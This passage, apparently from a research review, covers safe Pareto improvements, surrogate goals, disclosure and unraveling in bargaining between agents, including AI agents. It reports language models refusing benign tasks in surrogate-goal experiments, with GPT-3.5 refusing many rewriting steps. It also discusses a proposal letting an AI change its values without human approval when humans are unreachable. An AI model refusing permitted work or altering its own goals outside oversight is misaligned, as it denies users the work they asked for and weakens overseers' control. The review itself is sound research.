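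The bet must not affect how the drivers play. They must not be able to commit to daring before the sale, or they could drive up the price. They shouldn't learn the price until after they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. The buyer must have no way to influence them, since it makes money only if they clash. This last condition would be hard to guarantee in a dispute between states. Two pairs of drivers could do without a buyer by swapping their rights, so that each pair receives whatever the other has to hand over.

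All of these payments rely on the assumption that the parties can transfer value without loss and can afford any amount. That is a reasonable approximation for firms arguing over money, but a country that "loses" a token war would have to pay an amount that hurts it as much as the real war would have.

### How often random games allow an improvement

To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing each payoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each method, they recorded how often an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, treating every possible default outcome as equally likely. For scale, the two payoffs in a random cell sum to 1 on average. The average gains below count a game without an SPI as 0.

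| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Instructions to representatives, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
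| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |

Even without payments, token games apply slightly more often than the original method of instructing representatives, although they don't require seeing anybody's reasoning. Having less transparency therefore doesn't seem to make safe Pareto improvements much less applicable.

The 46% figure is less impressive than it looks because only one player can gain in 71% of those games, as in the lopsided version of Chicken. Excluding these, token games with payments help in about 13% of cases, barely more than the 12% for representatives with payments.

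Payments also make the players more likely to disagree about which SPI to choose. Where both can gain, they have the same favourite SPI 97% of the time if they instruct representatives without payments, but only 37% of the time if they use token games with payments. They may therefore have to bargain over the choice, although failing to agree only leaves them where they started.

Random payoffs are a crude model of real disputes. Many SPIs depend on actions that nobody would take by default, and these become rarer as a random game gets larger. Real conflicts may have more such actions, since people can usually think of something like leaving the army at home. The results also depend on which actions one rules out. If the players also avoid any action that does worse than some random mixture of others, the share of games with a plain token SPI rises from 9.0% to 13.5%.

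### Surrogate goals in language models

Surrogate goals limit disclosure in another way, because the threatener only has to believe that threats against the new goal will work as well as threats against the old one. In principle, an outsider could test this belief by observing the agent's behaviour, but the threatener would learn almost nothing from a single refusal. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 400 threats of each kind to distinguish a 50% concession rate for one kind from a 40% rate for the other.

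An agent must have a surrogate goal before anyone can verify it. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language-model agents the goal of preventing others from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

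The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** A surrounding program, or scaffold, first asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the program asks the model in a fresh conversation to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat. In a third conversation, the model responds to the rewritten text.
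- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This adds fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

The main measure was the gap between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change and how often it had given in to ordinary threats before, based on 20 answers per scenario. Fine-tuning produced the closest match. The three-step method was close behind, and prompting was far worse. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

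A good surrogate goal should also leave the model's other behavior unchanged. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. With the three-step method, the models' choices in these scenarios shifted by roughly 1–5%. They shifted by a little over 5% with a prompt that let the model reason first, by more than 10% with a prompt that didn't, and by about 9% after fine-tuning. Prompting also lowered some scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. The three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

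The scaffold did best overall because the model that decides whether to give in receives only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response to a surrogate threat must therefore match its response to an ordinary one. A model that handled everything in one conversation could infer that burning money wouldn't hurt its user and refuse more often. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the original text passes through unchanged, so the model behaves as if it had no surrogate goal.

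The method depends on those first two steps, which sometimes failed. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models also took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it, until the researchers clarified the instructions. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final instructions had to tell them not to, because otherwise the experiment couldn't have shown whether a surrogate goal made a difference. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones might well handle the individual steps more easily, but nobody appears to have repeated the tests.

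The scenarios are also simpler than real disputes. The target can only give in or refuse, and each ordinary threat has an obvious surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a target that could answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It's unclear what the matching response would be if the threatener burned money instead. In a dispute with three parties, an ordinary threat might harm a bystander whom the surrogate threat would not harm.

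A larger omission is that the threats are fixed texts and no threatener takes part, so the tests don't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless version. In the tested setup, it would have no reason to switch, because both versions are equally good for it. DiGiovanni describes making the agent care slightly more about the new goal, which would give the threatener a reason, but the experiments didn't include this. Oesterheld and colleagues say the goal must be credible to the threatener, but leave open how to achieve that.

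The scaffold might make this easier than fine-tuning would. An opponent could read the short program and its instructions, whereas a fine-tuned model's goal is encoded in billions of weights. An enclave could attest that the agent runs this program, but the opponent would also have to rule out other channels, such as a separate instruction to refuse any threat that has passed through the translator. The scaffold also makes the agent respond as if it cared about burnt money without making it care, so DiGiovanni's argument that a real stake in the surrogate goal discourages higher demands may not apply.

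### What stays visible, and who enforces the promise

In a token game, outsiders can see the agreement, the announcements, the lots, the payments and the final actions. They don't see why a driver announced "dare" or what it would have done against another opponent. The announcement does reveal how the driver would have played this game, but playing the game would have revealed that too.

To make the agreement, the parties also have to disclose their original payoffs, because they need to know these to write down the new ones. Suppose B would really lose 20 in a crash but has let A believe that it would lose 9. In the original game with "concede", B dares only if it thinks the chance of A daring is below about 8.7%. In the token game, this threshold is about 9.4%. If B puts the chance at 9%, it would have swerved by default but now announces "dare", and the guarantee fails. The change in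 the threshold is small here, but no one can detect the error by watching the game, because after-the-fact checks cover the parties' conduct and not the payoffs the agreement is based on.

Detecting a breach also doesn't prevent it. After "dare" and "swerve" in the game with "concede", B is supposed to concede and A to pay. B would gain 1 by swerving instead, and A would gain 3 by keeping the money. Since A never owes more than 5, it could deposit 5 with somebody beforehand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using reputation or legal contracts to enforce such promises. These are plausible for firms and for people with friends in common, but their main example is two countries that both claim a newly ice-free seaway, and no court can compel either of them.

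Clashes are the hardest part to enforce. If both drivers announce "dare" and the lots come out badly, they are supposed to crash. But each could gain 10 by swerving at the last moment, both would be glad to call it off, and no court would order them to crash. A better version would have both swerve and burn 5 each, which gives them the same −2 without a wreck. They could deposit the 5 in advance, but both would then ask for it back. If they expected to get it, announcing "dare" would carry no risk, so both would do it and end up with 3 each. That is worse than the default for a driver who would have won 5. Whoever holds the deposits must therefore refuse a joint request to return them, much as Hörner and colleagues' mediator must really quit when both countries claim to be strong. An outside bettor would help because it has bought a claim to the money and so has its own reason to insist on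 payment.

A party can still use the same kind of promise to make a threat. A driver in a game of Chicken who publicly gives up swerving has also disarmed, and anyone can check afterwards whether the driver kept the promise. Legal enforcement favours SPIs to some extent, since courts that uphold a promise to leave out loopholes would generally not uphold a promise to ruin a competitor who refuses to leave town. Reputation, however, supports threats as well as SPIs. An extortionist known for carrying out threats is as believable as a negotiator known for honouring agreements, and has the same reason to protect that reputation.

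## How parties can get around limited disclosure

None of the designs so far can stop a party from bypassing the private channel and proving its commitments in public. Whether these designs weaken threats therefore depends on who gains from public disclosure and on what others infer when a party doesn't disclose.

### Proof outside the private channel

Suppose again that B wants something worth 30 to each side, and can harm A by 100 while losing 10 itself. Some parties that make this threat have committed to carrying it out and the rest are bluffing, but A can't tell them apart. If only 20% are committed, A loses 20 on average by refusing and 30 by conceding. A therefore refuses them all, and a committed B carries out its threat and loses 10.

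Suppose B can publish a proof of its commitment. A concedes to anyone with a proof, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. A threatener that binds itself now gains 30 instead of losing 10, so more threateners will do it. But proofs can also help A. If half of all threateners had bound themselves and A couldn't tell which, it would do best to concede to all of them, whereas proofs let it ignore the bluffers.

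The parties could agree to exclude anyone who proves a threat outside the channel, and to play their defaults against that party. But this hardly deters a threatener who expects the target to concede. An SPI improves the outcome of clashes, and conceding prevents the clash, so the threatener doesn't expect to need the benefit it gives up.

### When silence gives a party away

Once committed threateners can prove their commitments, a threat without proof looks like a bluff. Economists call this unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument assumes that a party can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and that its audience draws conclusions from silence.

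Suppose country 2's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, each equally likely, and country 2 can prove the figure at no cost. If it does, country 1 offers it a share of the territory equal to that chance. If it doesn't, country 1 offers a share equal to the average of the chances that country 2 would keep quiet about.

| Countries that keep quiet | Offer to a quiet country | Countries that would rather prove their strength |
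|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

Even though disclosure is voluntary, only the weakest country eventually keeps quiet, and the others can infer its strength from its silence. A design that merely allows parties to keep their strength private may therefore protect none of them.

One reason unraveling can stop is that country 1 may not know whether country 2 has any proof to show, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), full disclosure fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and a party can't prove that it has none. Suppose half of all countries have no proof, whatever their strength. Countries at 0.3 and 0.4 that do have proof can now stay quiet and be mistaken for countries without it. A quiet country gets an offer of about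 0.46, so among countries with proof, only those at 0.5 or above show it.

Disclosure may also be costly, but a small cost isn't enough to prevent unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless some party would do worse by paying the cost than by letting others assume the worst about it. If proof costs 0.08, a country at 0.4 keeps 0.32 after proving its strength, which is more than the 0.3 it would get if country 1 assumed it was the weakest. But in another equilibrium, the countries at 0.3 and 0.4 both stay silent and each get 0.35. If proof costs 0.12, the country at 0.4 always prefers silence.

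In the war example with the hidden weak point, a country that allowed an inspection would lose 0.3 from the surprise attack that followed. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional devices prevent that loss, but a strong country then no longer has an innocent reason to refuse disclosure, so refusal looks more like a sign of weakness.

Evidence for one fact can also reveal another that an opponent could exploit. The village with its camp on the mountain, for example, couldn't prove how strong its warriors were without showing the enemy where to land. In other cases, a party has no evidence that distinguishes it from every other type. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unraveling usually fails in such cases, but finds conditions under which parties that chose what to learn still reveal everything.

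Vagueness is more attractive when making threats because the target can often only concede or refuse. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show that unraveling can fail when the audience has only a few possible responses. In their example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the full package only if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. Suppose the seller profits only from the full package. Every seller with a quality above 1/2 can then prove that it is above 1/2 and disclose nothing more. The average quality of these sellers is 3/4, so the buyer takes the full package from all of them.

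The same numbers apply to extortion. Suppose the probability that B would carry out its threat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and A concedes only if it expects a probability of at least 75%. If every threatener with a probability above 50% proves only that it is above 50%, A expects 75% on average and concedes to half of all threateners. If they had to prove the exact figure, A would concede to only a quarter. A can protect itself by always assuming the lowest probability that fits the proof. Threateners with a probability above 75% then have to prove that theirs is at least 75%, and A doesn't concede to the others.

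Ali and colleagues study parties that never gain by fully revealing their private information. For example, if a buyer proves exactly what a good is worth to her, the seller charges that amount and she gains nothing. In such cases, disclosure can lead to almost any outcome that the buyer could have achieved by choosing in advance what the seller would learn. This finding assumes, among other things, that for any evidence the buyer might show, the seller could draw a conclusion bad enough for her to deter her from showing it.

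For example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.5. If buyers can prove which half of the range they are in, the seller still charges 0.5 in the upper half but lowers the price to 0.25 in the lower half. Buyers with values between 0.25 and 0.5 now buy the good, the seller earns more, and nobody loses. But there is another equilibrium, in which the seller assumes that anyone who isn't precise has the highest value, so all buyers reveal their exact values and gain nothing. As Ali and colleagues point out for insurance, having the option to disclose can leave the informed party worse off.

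If the parties decide what to disclose, they are more likely to reveal the threatener's commitment than the target's default. The threatener wants others to see its commitment, just as a strong country wants others to see its army. But an extortionist who knows exactly how much the target would give up can demand that much, so the target has reason to hide its default, as a buyer has reason to hide how much an item is worth to them.

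### Refusing to look

If a design can't stop B from publishing a proof, A might refuse to read it. In the scheduling game, if one assistant always picks its own favourite slot and the other reads its code and gives way, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. An assistant that doesn't read the other's code can't be made to give way like this. But if neither assistant reads the other's code, both insist on their favourites and each gets 0.

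Refusing to read B's threat helps A only if B learns of the refusal before committing to the threat. If A reads the threat, A concedes and loses 30. If A refuses and B finds out in time, B has no reason to make the threat and A loses nothing. If B finds out too late, B carries out the threat and A loses 100. On average, A therefore gains by refusing only if the chance that B finds out in time is above 70%.

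A also has to convince B that it hasn't looked, which is difficult because ignorance is harder to prove than knowledge. A could let an enclave handle its messages and attest that the part of A that makes decisions never receives threats, but B might still suspect that A had heard about the threat some other way.

Even where there is no threat, a party that reads nothing can't recognise a renegotiation program, so it gives up the SPI and misses ordinary offers too. A filter could avoid some of this loss by reading B's whole program and reporting to A only whether B is willing to renegotiate and what the result is. But the filter must apply A's default to B's default, and if A's default gives in to proven threats, B can exploit it through the filter. A's protection therefore has to come from a default that doesn't respond to threats, which carries the same risk of a clash as refusing to read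 B's program.

### Softer conflict and higher demands

Parties can also undermine an SPI without proving anything, by asking for more because a clash has become less harmful. Similarly, in the militarization model, more countries armed when direct talks made war less likely.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100. If B demands 50, A always accepts. If B demands 60, A gives in 70% of the time, and otherwise they fight and each ends up with 10. Demanding 60 would then get B 45 on average, so B demands 50. Now suppose B expects an SPI that leaves each side with 35 instead of 10 after a fight. Demanding 60 would now get B 52.5 on average, so B writes its program to demand 60.

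Participation independence and foreknowledge independence both guard against inflated demands. As DiGiovanni defines them, participation independence requires that B would have chosen the same default if A had actually stayed out of the SPI, and foreknowledge independence requires that B would have chosen the same default if it had expected A to stay out. Both also require the SPI to leave the default's demand unchanged. If the parties choose their programs without seeing each other's choice, A's choice can't influence B's, so renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically. They don't automatically satisfy foreknowledge independence, because B's expectations can still influence its choice.

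Like the party in DiGiovanni's case that demands 60% from everybody, B satisfies participation independence here but violates foreknowledge independence. The table shows what this does to A:

| | If A gives in | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No SPI exists, so B demands 50 | 50 | No need to refuse |
| B expects an SPI, and A stays out | 40 | 10 |
| B expects an SPI, and A joins | 40 | 35 |

A does at least as well by joining as by staying out, as participation independence is meant to ensure, but A would have been better off if nobody had invented the SPI. DiGiovanni notes that an advantage of foreknowledge independence is that a party's plans for an SPI don't increase the risk of conflict with others who refuse to use one. This example suggests a stronger reason to want foreknowledge independence, because without it an SPI can leave even a willing participant worse off than if SPIs didn't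 exist.

### Proving that a demand was not raised

Hiding B's demand also hides the evidence that B didn't raise it. If A can read the program, it can see that B demands 60 from everyone, but if it sees only the result of a sealed computation, it can't tell whether B inflated its demand or even whether B treats participants differently. Over many disputes, A might notice that more of them end in a clash (in this example, 30% instead of none), but it can't see that pattern in a single dispute.

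A zero-knowledge proof of participation independence wouldn't be enough to protect A, because B could truthfully give one in the example above, where A ends up worse off. B could also commit cryptographically to its demand before anyone proposes an SPI, then prove later that the demand hasn't changed. This would help show foreknowledge independence, but only if B hadn't expected the proposal.

A party could also let a representative with a surrogate goal do all its bargaining. Suppose B's representative dislikes a softened clash as much as B would dislike a real one. The representative then values a softened clash at 10, not 35, so demanding 60 is still worth only 45 to it, and it demands 50 instead. If A only had to verify the change of goal, the demands could stay hidden.

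But even if the representative sets the demands, B may choose an unusually aggressive representative or make other commitments before delegating, knowing that a surrogate goal will make clashes harmless. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about a person who will instruct an AI to manage their resources in 20 years. If that person makes many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect to use surrogate goals, delegating will come too late to prevent the inflation.

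The representative must also be allowed to adopt the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

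Finally, even an honest representative may have to pay more, because the discount on surrogate threats puts the threatener in a stronger bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates this effect with Nash's bargaining solution. Let T be what a carried-out threat costs the target, as the representative sees it, and C what it costs the threatener. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. The payment R that maximises (αT − R)(αC + R) is

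R = α(T − C)/2.

For a fully credible threat with T at 100, lowering C from 10 to 9 raises the payment from 45 to 45.5. Lowering it to 6.4, as in the earlier example where B doubted the surrogate goal, raises the payment to 46.8. To choose the smallest discount that works, A would have to know how attractive each threat is to B. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know this perfectly. If B keeps its costs private, A has to offer a larger discount to be safe, which raises the payment under the surrogate goal.

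### Whether parties would join

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone joins, but each party decides for itself whether to join, and may worry that others will bargain harder against anyone willing to do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues show when a party can dismiss this worry. They assume that each party maximises its expected payoff given its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other's program.

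The key condition, a no-punishment assumption, is that if two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each treats the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because a renegotiation program behaves just like its default when no renegotiation occurs, so there is nothing to punish.

Under this assumption, putting one's default inside a renegotiation program never does harm. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the result is the same as with the default alone. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for both. So if parties renegotiate whenever doing so can't hurt them, they all will.

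Limited disclosure can make the no-punishment assumption more realistic, because others can't punish a party for joining unless they know it joined. The parties could enter "yes" or "no" in a secure computation that reports only whether both entered "yes". A party that enters "no" always sees "no", so it learns nothing about the other's answer.

### A guaranteed minimum

Parties that are willing to renegotiate may still fail to agree if they propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore look for an outcome both sides can always accept. They use the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome.

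In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are 5 for A and 1 for B, 3 each, 1 for A and 5 for B, and averages of these. The lowest payoff either driver gets in any of these outcomes is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 each. The drivers could average this payoff with a lottery in which they both swerve five times in six and crash once in six. A certain crash gives each driver −9, so the guarantee is worth 10 to each, which is most of the 12 that each would gain if both swerved.

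To reach this minimum, each program announces a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults. After a crash, A can safely add every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A anything from 1 to 5. B can do the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome they both add is the one that gives each of them 1.

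A can risk making this offer because it gives B no more than B would have got by swerving while A dared. If A also offered 3 each, B might hold out for 3 when it would otherwise have accepted 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that B won't become less accommodating in response to A's addition, and they prove that each party then does at least as well with the addition as without it. If both make it, each gets at least the minimum.

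A party can't always add the minimum to its set, because against some opponents the rule might then choose the minimum over a better outcome for that party. Each program's set must therefore depend on what the other program would accept. This requires more information than comparing two fixed proposals, but a sealed computation could do the comparison without revealing to either side how much the other would have conceded.

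DiGiovanni and colleagues cannot guarantee the players more than this minimum. Suppose renegotiation runs for ten rounds, and each driver mistakenly believes that the other will probably concede nearly everything at the end. Given that belief, each driver's best choice is to offer only a tiny improvement per round, say 0.01, so they finish with 1.1 each instead of 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that however many rounds there are, some beliefs that satisfy their assumptions leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum.

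The guarantee doesn't stop the drivers from choosing more aggressive defaults. Normally, a driver dares only if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below 1/6. If a crash is certain to be replaced by an outcome worth 1 to each driver, daring is never worse than swerving, since it yields 5 instead of 3 when the other swerves and 1 either way when the other dares. Two drivers who would both have swerved and got 3 may now both dare and get 1. Their programs treat everyone alike, so the programs satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

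### Objections to the guarantee

DiGiovanni's agenda lists further doubts about these results, including one about the fallback offer. In the 2024 version, a program offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however stubborn that opponent is. Suppose B can accept 3 each after a crash or hold out for 5. If failure gives B −9, holding out is worthwhile only if B is at least 86% sure that A will give in. If failure gives B 1, B needs to be only 50% sure.

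The proposed remedy is to offer the minimum only to opponents that don't become more demanding because of it. DiGiovanni expects this to be straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works. Limited disclosure makes this remedy harder to apply, because someone has to check what B would have accepted from a program that didn't offer the minimum.

Another doubt is that agents may respond to coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other side uses SPIs. They might do this deliberately, because an agent that reacts to every detail of its opponent is easier to exploit. An agent that refuses all SPIs might then bargain harder against anyone known to use them. A public certificate showing only that a party joins SPIs would give such agents the information they need to do this. Parties could keep it from them by revealing their participation only to those who also join.

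The results also assume that the parties commit independently. An agent might instead announce its commitment early to influence the other's choice. A more advanced agent might respond to the beliefs or reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni and others found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but they still have to check this more precisely. Sealed submissions help if both sides use them, but a party that benefits from moving first can publish its program anyway.

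DiGiovanni and colleagues note that when one party moves first, its willingness to renegotiate could also signal private information to the other. For instance, if weak countries fear war more and are keener to renegotiate, a country that agrees first could look weak. Keeping each side's answer secret until both have agreed would prevent this.

### Choosing among improvements

Parties may also want different SPIs. In Chicken, an SPI could replace the crash with payoffs of 5 and 1, 3 each, or 1 and 5, and each driver prefers the option that gives them 5. If both insist on their preferred SPI, they crash as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it can resemble the bargaining problem that the SPI was meant to solve.

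The Pareto meet minimum is a partial solution, since the parties can fall back on it without agreeing on anything better. They need the same rule for choosing from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this creates no conflict of interest. Choosing a rule is like choosing a common programming language, because a party that dislikes the rule can get the same results as under another rule by changing which outcomes it accepts.

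The choice of SPI matters more in some disputes than in others. If the default is a threat of 100 units of harm, any reasonable SPI spares the target nearly all of it, and the SPIs differ mainly in smaller amounts. In Chicken, the difference between payoffs of 5 and 1 is large enough for the parties to fight over. Limited disclosure helps here because a party that openly lists everything it would accept encourages the other to hold out for whatever on the list is worst for that party. A mediator or secure computation can find the overlap without revealing either party's list to the other.

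### The justification gap

Even if the parties agree on an SPI, its definition shows only that it is better than the default, not that each party should choose it over its other options. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

In the desert example, the parliament of Aliceland knows the unarmed game is better than the default. But it could also order its commission to make an armed demand no matter what, and let Bobbesia see the order. If Bobbesia then backs down, Aliceland gets 2, which is the most it can get. If Bobbesia has given the same order, there is a war. The parliament can't decide whether to take this risk just by comparing the unarmed game with the default.

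In symbols, the definition compares Π(Γˢ) only with Π(Γ), and not with Π(Γ*) for every other game Γ* that a party might choose instead.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap with a transformation that applies to any default program, including one that always makes an armed demand. If the no-punishment assumption holds, a party can put whichever program it prefers inside a renegotiation program and do no worse. An aggressive party can therefore take part in renegotiation without becoming less aggressive.

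Oesterheld suggests that a party first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, leaving all its other options open, and only then consider further commitments. The party no longer has to choose between the surrogate goal and an aggressive commitment, because it can still make that commitment later. Limited disclosure matters for this solution, because the other side must be able to see that the party adopted the surrogate goal first. It doesn't affect the gap itself, which concerns the options a party compares in its own deliberations.
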